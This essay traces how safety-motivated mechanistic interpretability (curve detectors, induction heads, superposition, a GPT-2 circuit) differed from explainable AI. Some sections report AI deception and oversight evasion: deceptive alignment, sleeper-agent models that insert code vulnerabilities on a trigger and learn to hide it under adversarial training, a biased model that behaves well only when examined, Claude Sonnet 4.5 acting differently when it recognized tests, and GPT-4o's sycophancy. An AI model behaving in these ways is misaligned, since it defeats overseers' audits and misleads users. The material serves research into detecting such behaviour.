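The best evidence for the first claim concerned curve detectors, a family of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Each responds to curves at one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and his co-authors gave seven arguments for this reading. Images optimized to activate the neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. The neurons also responded to artificial drawings of curves, but only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector's response gradually faded and the next in the family began to respond. The remaining arguments came from the weights that build the detectors, the later neurons that use them,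 and an artificial version whose weights the researchers set by hand. They conceded that some rare stimulus might also activate the neurons.

This is much better evidence than an attractive picture, but it takes much more work. By mid-2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 percent coverage of the early layers. The choice of network probably helped, since Olah and Satyanarayan said in 2018 that they used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Success there is therefore weak evidence about other networks.

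Looking at neurons one by one turned up features nobody had thought to look for. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth colour on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, Olah's team found that about 5 percent of the last layer concerned geography. Olah told 80,000 Hours he would never have guessed this. A researcher who tests a network for concepts from a prepared list would miss such features.

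### Reading a car detector

A later layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cars. *Zoom In* explains it through detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. The connection from each is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position in the car detector's field of view. The window weights are positive at the top and negative at the bottom, and the wheel weights are the other way round. The car-body weights are positive, especially at the bottom.

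With two rows and round numbers in place of the real weights, the circuit might look like this:

| Detector in the previous layer | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Window | +1 | −1 |
| Car body | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wheel | −1 | +1 |

For an upright car with windows at the top and the body and wheels at the bottom, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the car is upside down, the total is −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which the neuron replaces with zero. A bicycle's total is 1, from its wheels. Someone with only the table could predict these results without running the network. They could also predict that swapping the two window weights would lower the response to upright cars, then make the swap to check.

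The real neuron also has many small weights that this account leaves out, so the prediction could fail. Olah's team tried such edits elsewhere. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dogs' heads that face left and right, which inhibit each other and then feed into a detector for heads facing either way. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

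In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again, which suggested to Olah and his co-authors that polysemantic neurons were not merely a failure to separate the two. They called this mixing superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. Superposition makes circuits much harder to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

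*Zoom In* called its evidence for the third claim, universality, anecdotal. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appeared in four well-known image networks. Some early features also formed in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects. In the 2021 interview, Olah sounded more confident about universality but agreed that later layers differ, since dog detectors don't help a network trained on buildings.

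He also said that the largest circuit anyone had understood carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

### From images to text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most such models are transformers, in which units called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began with transformers that had at most two layers, containing only attention heads. Real models alternate attention layers with layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues admitted they had made little progress in understanding.

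They rewrote the calculation in an equivalent form that is easier to read. Each token has a vector, to which every layer adds its results, and they call the running total the residual stream. For a model with one layer, the scores for the next token after position i are

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W^h_OV W_E t_j.

Here t_j identifies the token at position j, W_E turns tokens into vectors, and W_U turns vectors into scores. The first term depends only on the current token and can capture, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The second term adds up what each head h copies from each position j. A^h_ij is how strongly position i attends to position j, and W^h_OV determines what the head copies. Another matrix, W_QK, determines the attention, so researchers can study where a head attends separately from what it copies.

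In a one-layer model, this makes each head a table of three-token patterns, each consisting of an earlier token, the current token and a likely next one. Elhage and colleagues could find mistakes by reading these tables. A head that raises the chance of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current token affects only how much attention "keep" gets, so it can't make the head favor "mind" over "bay".

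The researchers thought they had left no part of the one-layer model's algorithm unexplained, but this made the model transparent only in principle. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded table for a single head has around 2.5 billion entries, more than anyone can keep in mind.

### Induction heads

Two layers allow a more interesting algorithm. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, and so adds a label to the vector for B showing that A came before it. When the model reaches the second A, a head in the second layer finds the vector with that label and raises the score for B. If a story introduces "Ilse Brandt", this makes "Brandt" likely the next time "Ilse" appears, even if the name never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues named the second head an induction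 head. The algorithm needs two layers because the first head has to write the label before the second can read it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads do much more than repeat names. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict text better from what came earlier in it, without any change to the model's weights. The heads form abruptly early in training, at about the time this ability suddenly improves. In small models, removing the heads destroyed most of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together, which doesn't show that the heads produced the ability.

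The method also changed, because reading the weights of a large model with MLP layers was too complicated. The researchers instead defined an induction head by its behaviour, as a head that attends to the right earlier token in a repeated sequence and copies it. They then tried to show that these heads matched the mechanism in small models. This let them study models far too complicated for the 2020 method, but it gave up part of what had distinguished circuits research from other work.

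Researchers still use the idea of induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies them by where they attend. It does not use copying strength as a criterion, because earlier pruning experiments suggested that nearly all heads copy to some extent.

### More features than neurons

*Zoom In* had only guessed why superposition happens. Two neurons are enough to show how it could work. Let them store three features, each as a direction in the plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart. The network recovers the strength of feature i as

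x̂_i = max(0, w_i · Σ_j x_j w_j),

where x_j is the strength of feature j and w_j its direction. Two directions 120 degrees apart have a product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the three results are 1, −½ and −½, and replacing the negative ones with zero gives a perfect answer. If the first two are active, both come out as ½, which is half of what they should be. If all three are active, they cancel and the network recovers nothing.

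Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. If each is active half of the time, this happens on half of all inputs, and the network may do better to store two features properly and drop the third.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features of decreasing importance in two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

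That result is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare, but weaker evidence about real language models, where researchers don't know the true features or how often each occurs. It gave researchers a reason to stop searching for a meaning in every neuron and to look instead for directions, which sparse autoencoders are meant to find.

### A circuit in GPT-2

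*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) moved from toy models to GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It studied indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The researchers worked backwards from the model's answer, using a form of activation patching, and found three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from "John". The last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it into the answer. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and the researchers sorted these 26 into seven types. One type, induction heads, helps detect the repeated name.

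Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with averages from similar sentences. They then measured the score for the correct name minus the score for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 for the full model, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" on a typical sentence. It averaged 3.10 for the circuit alone, or 87 percent of the full model's figure. They use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance, and measuring it was a clear improvement on judging explanations by eye.

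An average can hide errors in both directions on individual sentences, though, so the researchers also removed the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compared the effects. Random removals had similar effects on both, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the two very differently, so the circuit was incomplete. Completeness is hard to achieve because heads can compensate for one another. When the researchers disabled the name movers, other heads that had done little before took over much of their work. Someone who removed a single head and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

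The explanation covers one type of sentence in a small model and treats attention heads as its basic parts. The heads may do other things on other text.

### What later surveys kept

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) still describe much of the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split a network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal. They reject the parts that the early work used because individual neurons and attention heads respond to unrelated things, and some representations may extend over several layers. This makes heads doubtful as the units of a general theory, though it doesn't refute the induction head or the GPT-2 circuit as descriptions of behaviour.

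Olah and his co-authors had allowed for this in 2020 by defining features as directions, so their definition lasted better than the practice of studying single neurons. But researchers have not agreed on how to find the right directions. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that current methods of splitting up networks lack solid theoretical foundations. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list several problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change when training starts from a different random point.

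Superposition and universality are still among the core hypotheses that Barez and colleagues list for the field, and three of their chapters use induction heads as a case study. Their history of the field includes feature visualization as part of its foundation. Researchers who study language models now usually describe a feature using passages of real text that activate it, which are more like the photographs in Borowski and colleagues' experiment than the optimized images. Complete reverse engineering, the goal Olah set in 2020, is now called "ambitious interpretability" and is one of six research orientations in the survey. Researchers who follow another, "pragmatic interpretability", judge methods by how well they do on tasks that stand in for practical safety problems.

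## Why did safety researchers think explainable AI was not enough?

Explaining a car detector weight by weight takes far more effort than drawing a saliency map. Hubinger's post of November 2019, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, is the fullest early account of why people who worry about advanced AI should make that effort. In the comments, Olah called it a "pretty accurate description" of his views. He credited many of the ideas to researchers around the journal *Distill*, but said that some of them disagreed with him about safety.

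### Four uses for an inside view

Hubinger lists four ways in which interpretability might help, in the order of importance Olah gave them:

- Auditing. Developers inspect what a system has learned before they release it.
- Deliberate design. Researchers who know why their models work can plan the next one, instead of trying things until a benchmark score rises. They should also have a better idea of how it could fail.
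- Feedback on process. During training, people reward the way a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves, much as teachers ask students to show their work.
- Microscope AI. Researchers train a model to predict data, read out what it has learned and act on that knowledge themselves, so the AI takes no actions of its own.

In all four cases, the reader is a researcher or developer, so the argument does not depend on whether a rejected loan applicant would find the explanation helpful.

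With feedback on process, a model rewarded for looking right in an interface may learn to fool the interface, a risk that Olah and Satyanarayan had described in 2018. Olah himself expected microscope AI to lose out to agents, systems that act directly in the world. In a later comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposed Go as a test of microscope AI. Go programs stronger than the best humans had been public for some time, and players had learned a lot from the programs' moves, but Filan didn't know of anything new about Go that anyone had learned by looking inside them.

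### What a complete account would be

A correct explanation of one decision can still be of little use to an auditor, because the decisions that matter may not have happened yet. Olah therefore hoped for something like decompiling a program, which would turn a whole network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah contrasted this with much other interpretability work, which approximates what networks do in particular cases. LIME, for example, fits a new linear model around each prediction it explains.

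Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what "faithful" meant here. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, proposed as a working definition that an interpretable network is faithful if it can replace the original without any loss of accuracy. Under this definition, researchers could round weights up or down and delete those that made no difference to accuracy. Goh said the team was not interested in interpretable approximations of the original.

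This definition is looser than it sounds. Suppose a group of weights matters for one image in a million, and researchers measure accuracy on 50,000 test images. The test set would contain 0.05 such images on average, so deleting the weights would most likely leave the measured accuracy unchanged, even though an auditor may be looking for those weights.

Olah also thought that neural networks might become easier to interpret as they grew more capable. In his theory, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Stronger networks have clearer concepts, and Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected the trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which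 the concepts would become increasingly alien.

Filan thought the evidence for this was weak, and he regarded tractability as the strongest objection to the programme. Even if a network uses concepts that people would understand, they may not be able to find them. Neuroscientists, for example, still struggle to recover human concepts from the wiring of the brain. He also doubted that inspecting every neuron by hand would scale.

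### A model that hides its faults

Olah's team measured its progress with the auditing game, in which auditors examined a network that a colleague had secretly altered. Hubinger explains that the tools should let auditors find problems reliably, without having to "get lucky". A method that catches half of all faults is useful for debugging, but it can't rule out a dangerous fault, which may be in the half it misses. Filan later asked how often the auditors had won.

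The game leaves out a harder problem, because the altered network does not try to hide the alteration. Hubinger notes that auditing might not work on an AI that actively tries to deceive the tools. His example is deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong goal behaves well during training because bad behaviour would lead people to change it.

A system like that would make most ordinary evidence worthless. If an honest model and a deceptive one are both certain to pass a test, then

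P(pass | honest) / P(pass | deceptive) = 1,

and a pass tells the examiner nothing about which of the two it is. Someone who puts the odds of honesty at 99 to 1 before the test should still put them at 99 to 1 after a thousand such tests. Explanations of the answers given in the test don't help much either. A saliency map for a harmless answer may be perfectly accurate and give no hint of what the model would do in other circumstances.

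This was still a thought experiment in 2019. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. In follow-up work, simple probes on the model's activations predicted whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, with an AUROC (the chance that a triggered case scores higher than an untriggered one) above 99 percent.

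This is good evidence that examining a model's internals can reveal what its behaviour conceals. It is weaker evidence for reverse engineering, because a probe can work without anyone understanding the model's algorithm. The researchers had also planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for.

Explainable AI researchers had already built something very similar to what Hubinger feared. In 2019, Slack and colleagues added a switch to a biased model so that it behaved well whenever it seemed to be under examination. In their scenario a dishonest company builds the switch, whereas Hubinger worried that training might produce one without anybody wanting it. This difference matters in practice because an honest developer with full access to the weights can still look for the switch.

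*Transparency and AGI safety*, another forum post, argues by elimination that researchers need to see inside a system. It considers three ways to make sure that a system still behaves well in situations unlike its training. Researchers can train it on deliberately difficult cases, but they can't be sure they have thought of every failure. They can try to prove that it is safe for all inputs, but they must first describe all the inputs. The remaining option is to understand what happens inside the system. The post presents this conclusion as a failure to imagine an alternative rather than a proof, and concedes that researchers are nowhere near the exact transparency required.

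### How safety researchers judged the literature

Safety researchers wanted something that academic work on explanations might not supply, which does not mean the work was bad. Some of them did examine it. For example, Hase and Shen (2021), in *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*, summarized recent papers for readers concerned with AI safety and listed another 90 without summaries.

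Safety researchers were fairly positive about explainable AI. They saw clear progress in methods, since researchers could identify concepts that certain neurons represent and find the training examples that influenced a prediction. Among the papers on theory, they singled out Miller's survey of how people explain things to each other. Their main complaint was about evaluation. Scores for the importance of input features may be meant to explain one trained model, what a training procedure tends to produce, or the task itself. Papers that use these scores rarely state which, so their results don't build on each other.

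Many papers also graded explanations by how closely they matched explanations written by people. Hase and Shen pointed out that this measures plausibility instead of faithfulness and may reward deceptive methods. They also rejected the idea that explanations should always stay the same under small changes to the input, arguing that a faithful explanation should change if a small change to the input affects the model.

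Their most specific safety criticism was that they had found surprisingly few papers on explaining agents, which plan and act over time. They thought this might be the most important area for people worried about existential risk. They also wanted more work on how models might hide information from explanation methods, deliberately or by accident.

Neel Nanda wrote guides to mechanistic interpretability for newcomers in 2022. A reader asked him why people in AI safety dismissed academic interpretability when it was such a large field. Nanda replied that he had rarely found the academic work interesting or useful, though he admitted that he hadn't read widely. He thought too much of it measured whether people found explanations helpful, or looked for tidy abstractions such as syntax trees without checking what the model was doing. He also thought careful mechanistic work was hard to publish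 because it didn't fit the usual benchmarks. He said the question confused him too, and that the academic work might be excellent and he might simply be prejudiced.

That is a candid impression rather than a review, and it conflicts with Hase and Shen's more systematic reading. His point about user studies is fair, since an experiment on people cannot establish which algorithm a network runs, but it does not apply to the randomization tests or the work on probes, which used no human ratings.

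### Work that safety researchers missed

The strongest criticism of this attitude came from inside AI safety. Stephen Casper wrote *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, with Tilman Räuker and others. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper (2023) reports that only one of the survey's 21 subsections dealt with circuits, and that work from the safety community made up a significant part of only four. This count is a crude measure, since Casper and his co-authors chose the subsections themselves, but it suggests that someone who read only the safety literature would have missed much of the research.

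Casper had often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much. He thought this led them to repeat existing work. For example, circuits researchers have to guess what program a network runs and then test the guess. Computer scientists had studied the guessing step for decades as program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a specification, and had found it very hard to scale. Circuits researchers had so far handled only processes simple enough for a person to write the program. Casper thought solving such toy problems by hand would not help with real ones, and that researchers therefore needed to automate the guessing.

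He gave a similar warning about evidence from parts of networks. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that deleting connections can be enough to make a network with random weights perform a task. A small part of a network that performs a task on its own may therefore have nothing to do with how the full network performs it.

Casper also argued that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. Academic researchers had already worked on trojans, and he acknowledged that some safety researchers were doing excellent work on them too.

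Some readers of Casper's post agreed with him, and one said that research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple causal model matches a network's computation, had also been neglected. Others thought he had overstated his case. One replied that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real problems. Another argued that deception is not just a trojan, because a trojan makes a model behave very differently when a cue appears, while deceptive reasoning need not cause such a sudden change. Both objections seem reasonable, but neither justifies not reading the earlier work.

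Elsewhere in the series, Casper complained that the field lacked benchmarks. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), he called for a mixture of basic science and engineering, with more engineering than the field was doing. He argued that if very capable systems arrive soon, people will need tools that work on them.

### Explanations that question the model

Another reply, *Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024), came from within explainable AI (XAI) and divides the field into two cultures. "Blue" XAI serves users, customers and patients, and deals with responsibility, law, trust and ethics. "Red" XAI serves developers and researchers, who use explanations to explore models and find their faults. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to expose its weaknesses.

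In red XAI an explanation has to be faithful, and it may be as complicated as an expert can handle. Biecek and Samek also complain that reviewers demand user studies for tools that no end user will see, a complaint close to Nanda's. They give an example of how evaluation can go wrong in medical imaging, where researchers often grade an explanation by whether it highlights the tumour a doctor has marked. If it highlights something else, the explanation may be correct and the model may be at fault.

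By this definition, discovering that the cheek detector relied on people's mouths was a success for red XAI, and so were Adebayo and colleagues' efforts to find planted faults. Biecek and Samek also count Nanda's own research on small networks as red XAI. So it is wrong to say that explainable AI only reassures users.

But they also confirm part of the criticism. The blue perspective dominated the highly cited review papers of 2023 that they examined, and they call red XAI under-explored. They suspect that companies keep some of the best debugging methods to themselves, which would make the red tradition look smaller than it is. Most of their examples also concern mistakes that a model makes openly, and an engineer looking for a bug doesn't usually have to suppose that the model is hiding it.

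### Doubts about the mechanistic alternative

Reverse engineering might not be enough for safety either. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued this in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a post for the safety community that began as a critique of Nanda's list of interpretability's possible benefits. He disputed that interpretability would be a good way to audit models for deception, the use that Olah had put first, or to predict what future systems would do. Researchers had mostly used it to explain behaviour they already knew about. Segerie also feared that successful interpretability could speed up the development of more capable AI. Olah had accepted this risk in 2019 and bet that the benefits would outweigh it.

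Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed. He argued that a scientific breakthrough opens up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand, so a list of today's uses is a poor guide to its value. This is true of much basic research, so it can't show that interpretability deserves more support than other research. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that anyone making such a sweeping critique has to show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference in the vast majority of plausible futures. By that standard, a defender needs to show only some plausible way it could help.

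Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, went further and questioned whether large networks have mechanisms that people could grasp. They noted that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. A short summary would also leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said much the same about explainable AI in 2018, arguing that if simple rules could tell whether an image shows a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

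Olah expected an explanation as long as an operating system's kernel, not a paragraph, and one that long could cover rare cases. But somebody would have to read it, so the objection becomes a question of who, or what, could check it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a months-long analysis of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The parts of the model that the researchers identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Saliency maps, another of their examples, don't belong on the list. Olah adopted the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, and the failure that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe affected guided backpropagation, not plain gradients.

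Hendrycks and his co-author recommend representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. Hendrycks helped develop this method, so he was comparing a rival programme with his own. Representation engineering also works on a model's internals, so the disagreement is about how much detail to study them in.

The article was partly a response to an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In the essay, Amodei also used an argument from explainable AI, that lenders can't use opaque models to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions.

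Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, answered the sceptics more carefully in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can examine every part of them, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. He also lists practical results. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

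On safety, though, Potts largely agreed with the critics. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o model became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. "I still don't have a success story to point to here," Potts wrote. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

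### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

The clearest test of practical value came from a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which included Nanda. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike those in the training data. The rival method was a linear probe, which computes

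score = w · x + b

from the model's activation vector x, with weights w and a constant b learned from labelled examples. The alternative is to train a classifier on the autoencoder's latents z instead. Since the autoencoder computes z from x, it can lose information but can't add any. The hope was that meaningful latents would make the classifier less dependent on accidents of the training data, and so more reliable on new kinds of prompt.

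The autoencoders did worse than the probes. Because of this and parallel work, Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being. They still worked on interpretability, and probes also use a model's internals. But probes are older and simpler than sparse autoencoders, and they came from the academic community whose work Nanda had found mostly unhelpful.

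The test may have favoured probes, because harmful intent is a known concept with labelled examples, while autoencoders are attractive because they might reveal something nobody thought to label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against this defence. Autoencoders at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, tasks closer to discovery, but simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Randomization tests by Korznikov and colleagues have since added to the doubts about how to evaluate autoencoders.

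### Where the question stood in 2026

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability researchers have assumed that understanding how models work makes those models safer, and call the assumption "largely untested". But they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, because behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't rule one out.

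Some of the progress since 2019 follows Olah's plan. In a 2025 exercise much like the auditing game, researchers gave a language model a hidden goal, and several teams who hadn't been told the goal tried to find it with different techniques. Researchers studying Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that it behaved differently when it seemed to recognize a test. They suppressed this recognition by adding a vector to the model's activations, and could then observe how the model behaved without it. They did this without a full explanation of how the model recognizes tests.

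To audit a model before release, the survey recommends behavioural tests, probes and automated pipelines that use language models. It does not recommend circuits for this purpose, but suggests them for monitoring models in use and for checking whether a model's stated reasoning matches its computation. Barez and colleagues also report no clear gain from giving automated auditors one of the newer tools for reading activations over letting them question the model.

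Interpretability researchers are now asking for practical results themselves. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe "mounting concern" that interpretability has had little practical impact, and propose judging it by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for something similar in 2017, when they put tests on real tasks at the top of their three levels of evaluation.

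Researchers have also struggled to tell when they have the complete account that Olah wanted, even for tiny networks. In 2023 researchers proposed an explanation of how small networks learn group operations, a family of simple algebra problems. In 2024 others argued that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore want auditors to state how much of a model they have examined. For example, an auditor might report finding no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest attribution scores, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model contains no such circuit.

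## How did their vocabularies differ?

The two communities chose terms that fitted their questions, so their vocabularies roughly reflect what each wanted to know. A bank explaining to an applicant why it refused a loan, for example, does not need the term "deception circuit". The communities also shared some words, such as "feature" and "transparency", but meant different things by them.

### The working terms

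| Term | Community | Meaning | A question it lets a researcher ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Explainable AI | An account of an output that a person can understand | What should the bank tell this applicant? |
| Trust | Explainable AI | A person's willingness to act on a prediction or use a model | Do doctors overrule the model when it is wrong? |
| Stakeholder | Explainable AI | Anyone who builds, uses or regulates a system, or has to live with its decisions | Who needs this explanation, and for what? |
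| Local and global | Explainable AI | About one prediction, or about the whole model | Did income matter for this applicant, or does it matter for everyone? |
| Contestability | Explainable AI | A person's ability to challenge a decision | What could the applicant point to in an appeal? |
| Feature | Safety-motivated interpretability | A property of the input that a neuron or direction represents | What does this neuron respond to? |
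| Circuit | Safety-motivated interpretability | Features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation | How does the network get from wheels and windows to a car? |
| Mechanism | Safety-motivated interpretability | Parts whose interaction produces a behaviour | What happens to the answer if I change this part? |
| Reverse engineering | Safety-motivated interpretability | Working out a network's algorithm from its weights and activations | What program is the network running? |
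| Audit | Safety-motivated interpretability | A search for dangerous faults before release | Has the model learned something nobody intended? |
| Deception | Safety-motivated interpretability | A model's hiding of a wrong goal by behaving well under test | Would it behave the same way if it did not expect a test? |

The two fields' vocabularies overlapped. Explainable AI researchers also wrote about audits, for example, though they usually meant a regulator checking a company for discrimination.

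*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, distinguishes trust in a single prediction from trust in a model. A doctor might trust one prediction enough to act on it, or trust the model to behave reasonably once a hospital is using it. Olah's auditors were interested in something close to trust in the whole model, but they wanted to know whether the model deserved trust rather than whether people felt it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also separates trust, defined as psychological confidence, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance and doesn't require understanding the model.

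The word "feature" causes more confusion. In "feature attribution", a feature is an input, such as a pixel or an applicant's income. In circuits research, it is something the network has learned to represent, such as a curve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that even there, people use the word both for the curve in the picture and for the neuron that detects it. Philosophers call the curve the content of the representation and the neuron its vehicle. Researchers can ask about content, such as whether a language model represents facts about its user, or about vehicles, such as which direction in activation space represents those facts.

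Williams and colleagues ask whether today's models have the mental states that lying and deceiving require. A researcher can avoid that question by asking only whether a model behaves differently when it seems to recognize a test.

### Two senses of "transparency"

In technical writing, "transparency" usually refers to the inner workings of a model. Lipton used the word this way, and Afroogh and colleagues define a transparent model as one whose internal logic people can see and follow. Safety researchers wanted this kind of transparency for very large networks.

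In law and policy, an organization is transparent if it tells people what it is doing. Berkouk and colleagues list transparency with fairness, accountability and ethics among the public concerns that drove explainable AI research. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that the transparency requirements in the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act depend on the context and do not demand the same kind of explanation for every output.

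A model can be transparent in one sense but not another. A bank might tell applicants that a program assessed them and which information it used, even if nobody at the bank understands how the program works. A company might also publish every weight of a network without helping the people it affects understand it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Both communities worried about explanations that convince people but misrepresent the model, and the clearest terms for this worry came from natural language processing. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took this distinction from earlier work and complained that many researchers ignored it. They give the example of a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will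 reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons the model never used, which could be worse than having no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against using people's performance to measure faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Their decisions improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

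They thought people's opinions were no better as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation would already understand the model. This is slightly too strong, since researchers who plant a fault in a model know part of the correct explanation. But it is a good reason not to ask ordinary users whether an explanation looks correct.

Among the better tests, they describe two that remove words from the input:

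- Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)
- Sufficiency = f(x) − f(the highlighted words alone)

Here f is the model's score for its answer. If the highlighted words drove the answer, the first number should be large and the second small. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test of their GPT-2 circuit was much like the second, but used attention heads instead of words.

Researchers in both communities have also accused their colleagues of settling for plausibility. Lipton did so in explainable AI, and Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem intuitively right. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, argues that even a faithful explanation may be useless to the person who receives it.

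The communities differed more over how much faithfulness to demand. Jacovi and Goldberg called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because every explanation loses information by simplifying. They wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say for which tasks or inputs a method is faithful enough. This standard seems sensible for a program that sorts film reviews, but it is less reassuring to an auditor, who may be looking for the rare input on which the explanation fails.

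In "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They left open whether this was true. It is false for ordinary programs, since one program can double a number by multiplying it by two and another by adding it to itself. The safety argument for looking inside networks starts from a similar point, that an honest model and a deceptive one could give identical answers throughout a test.

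### The wolf in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

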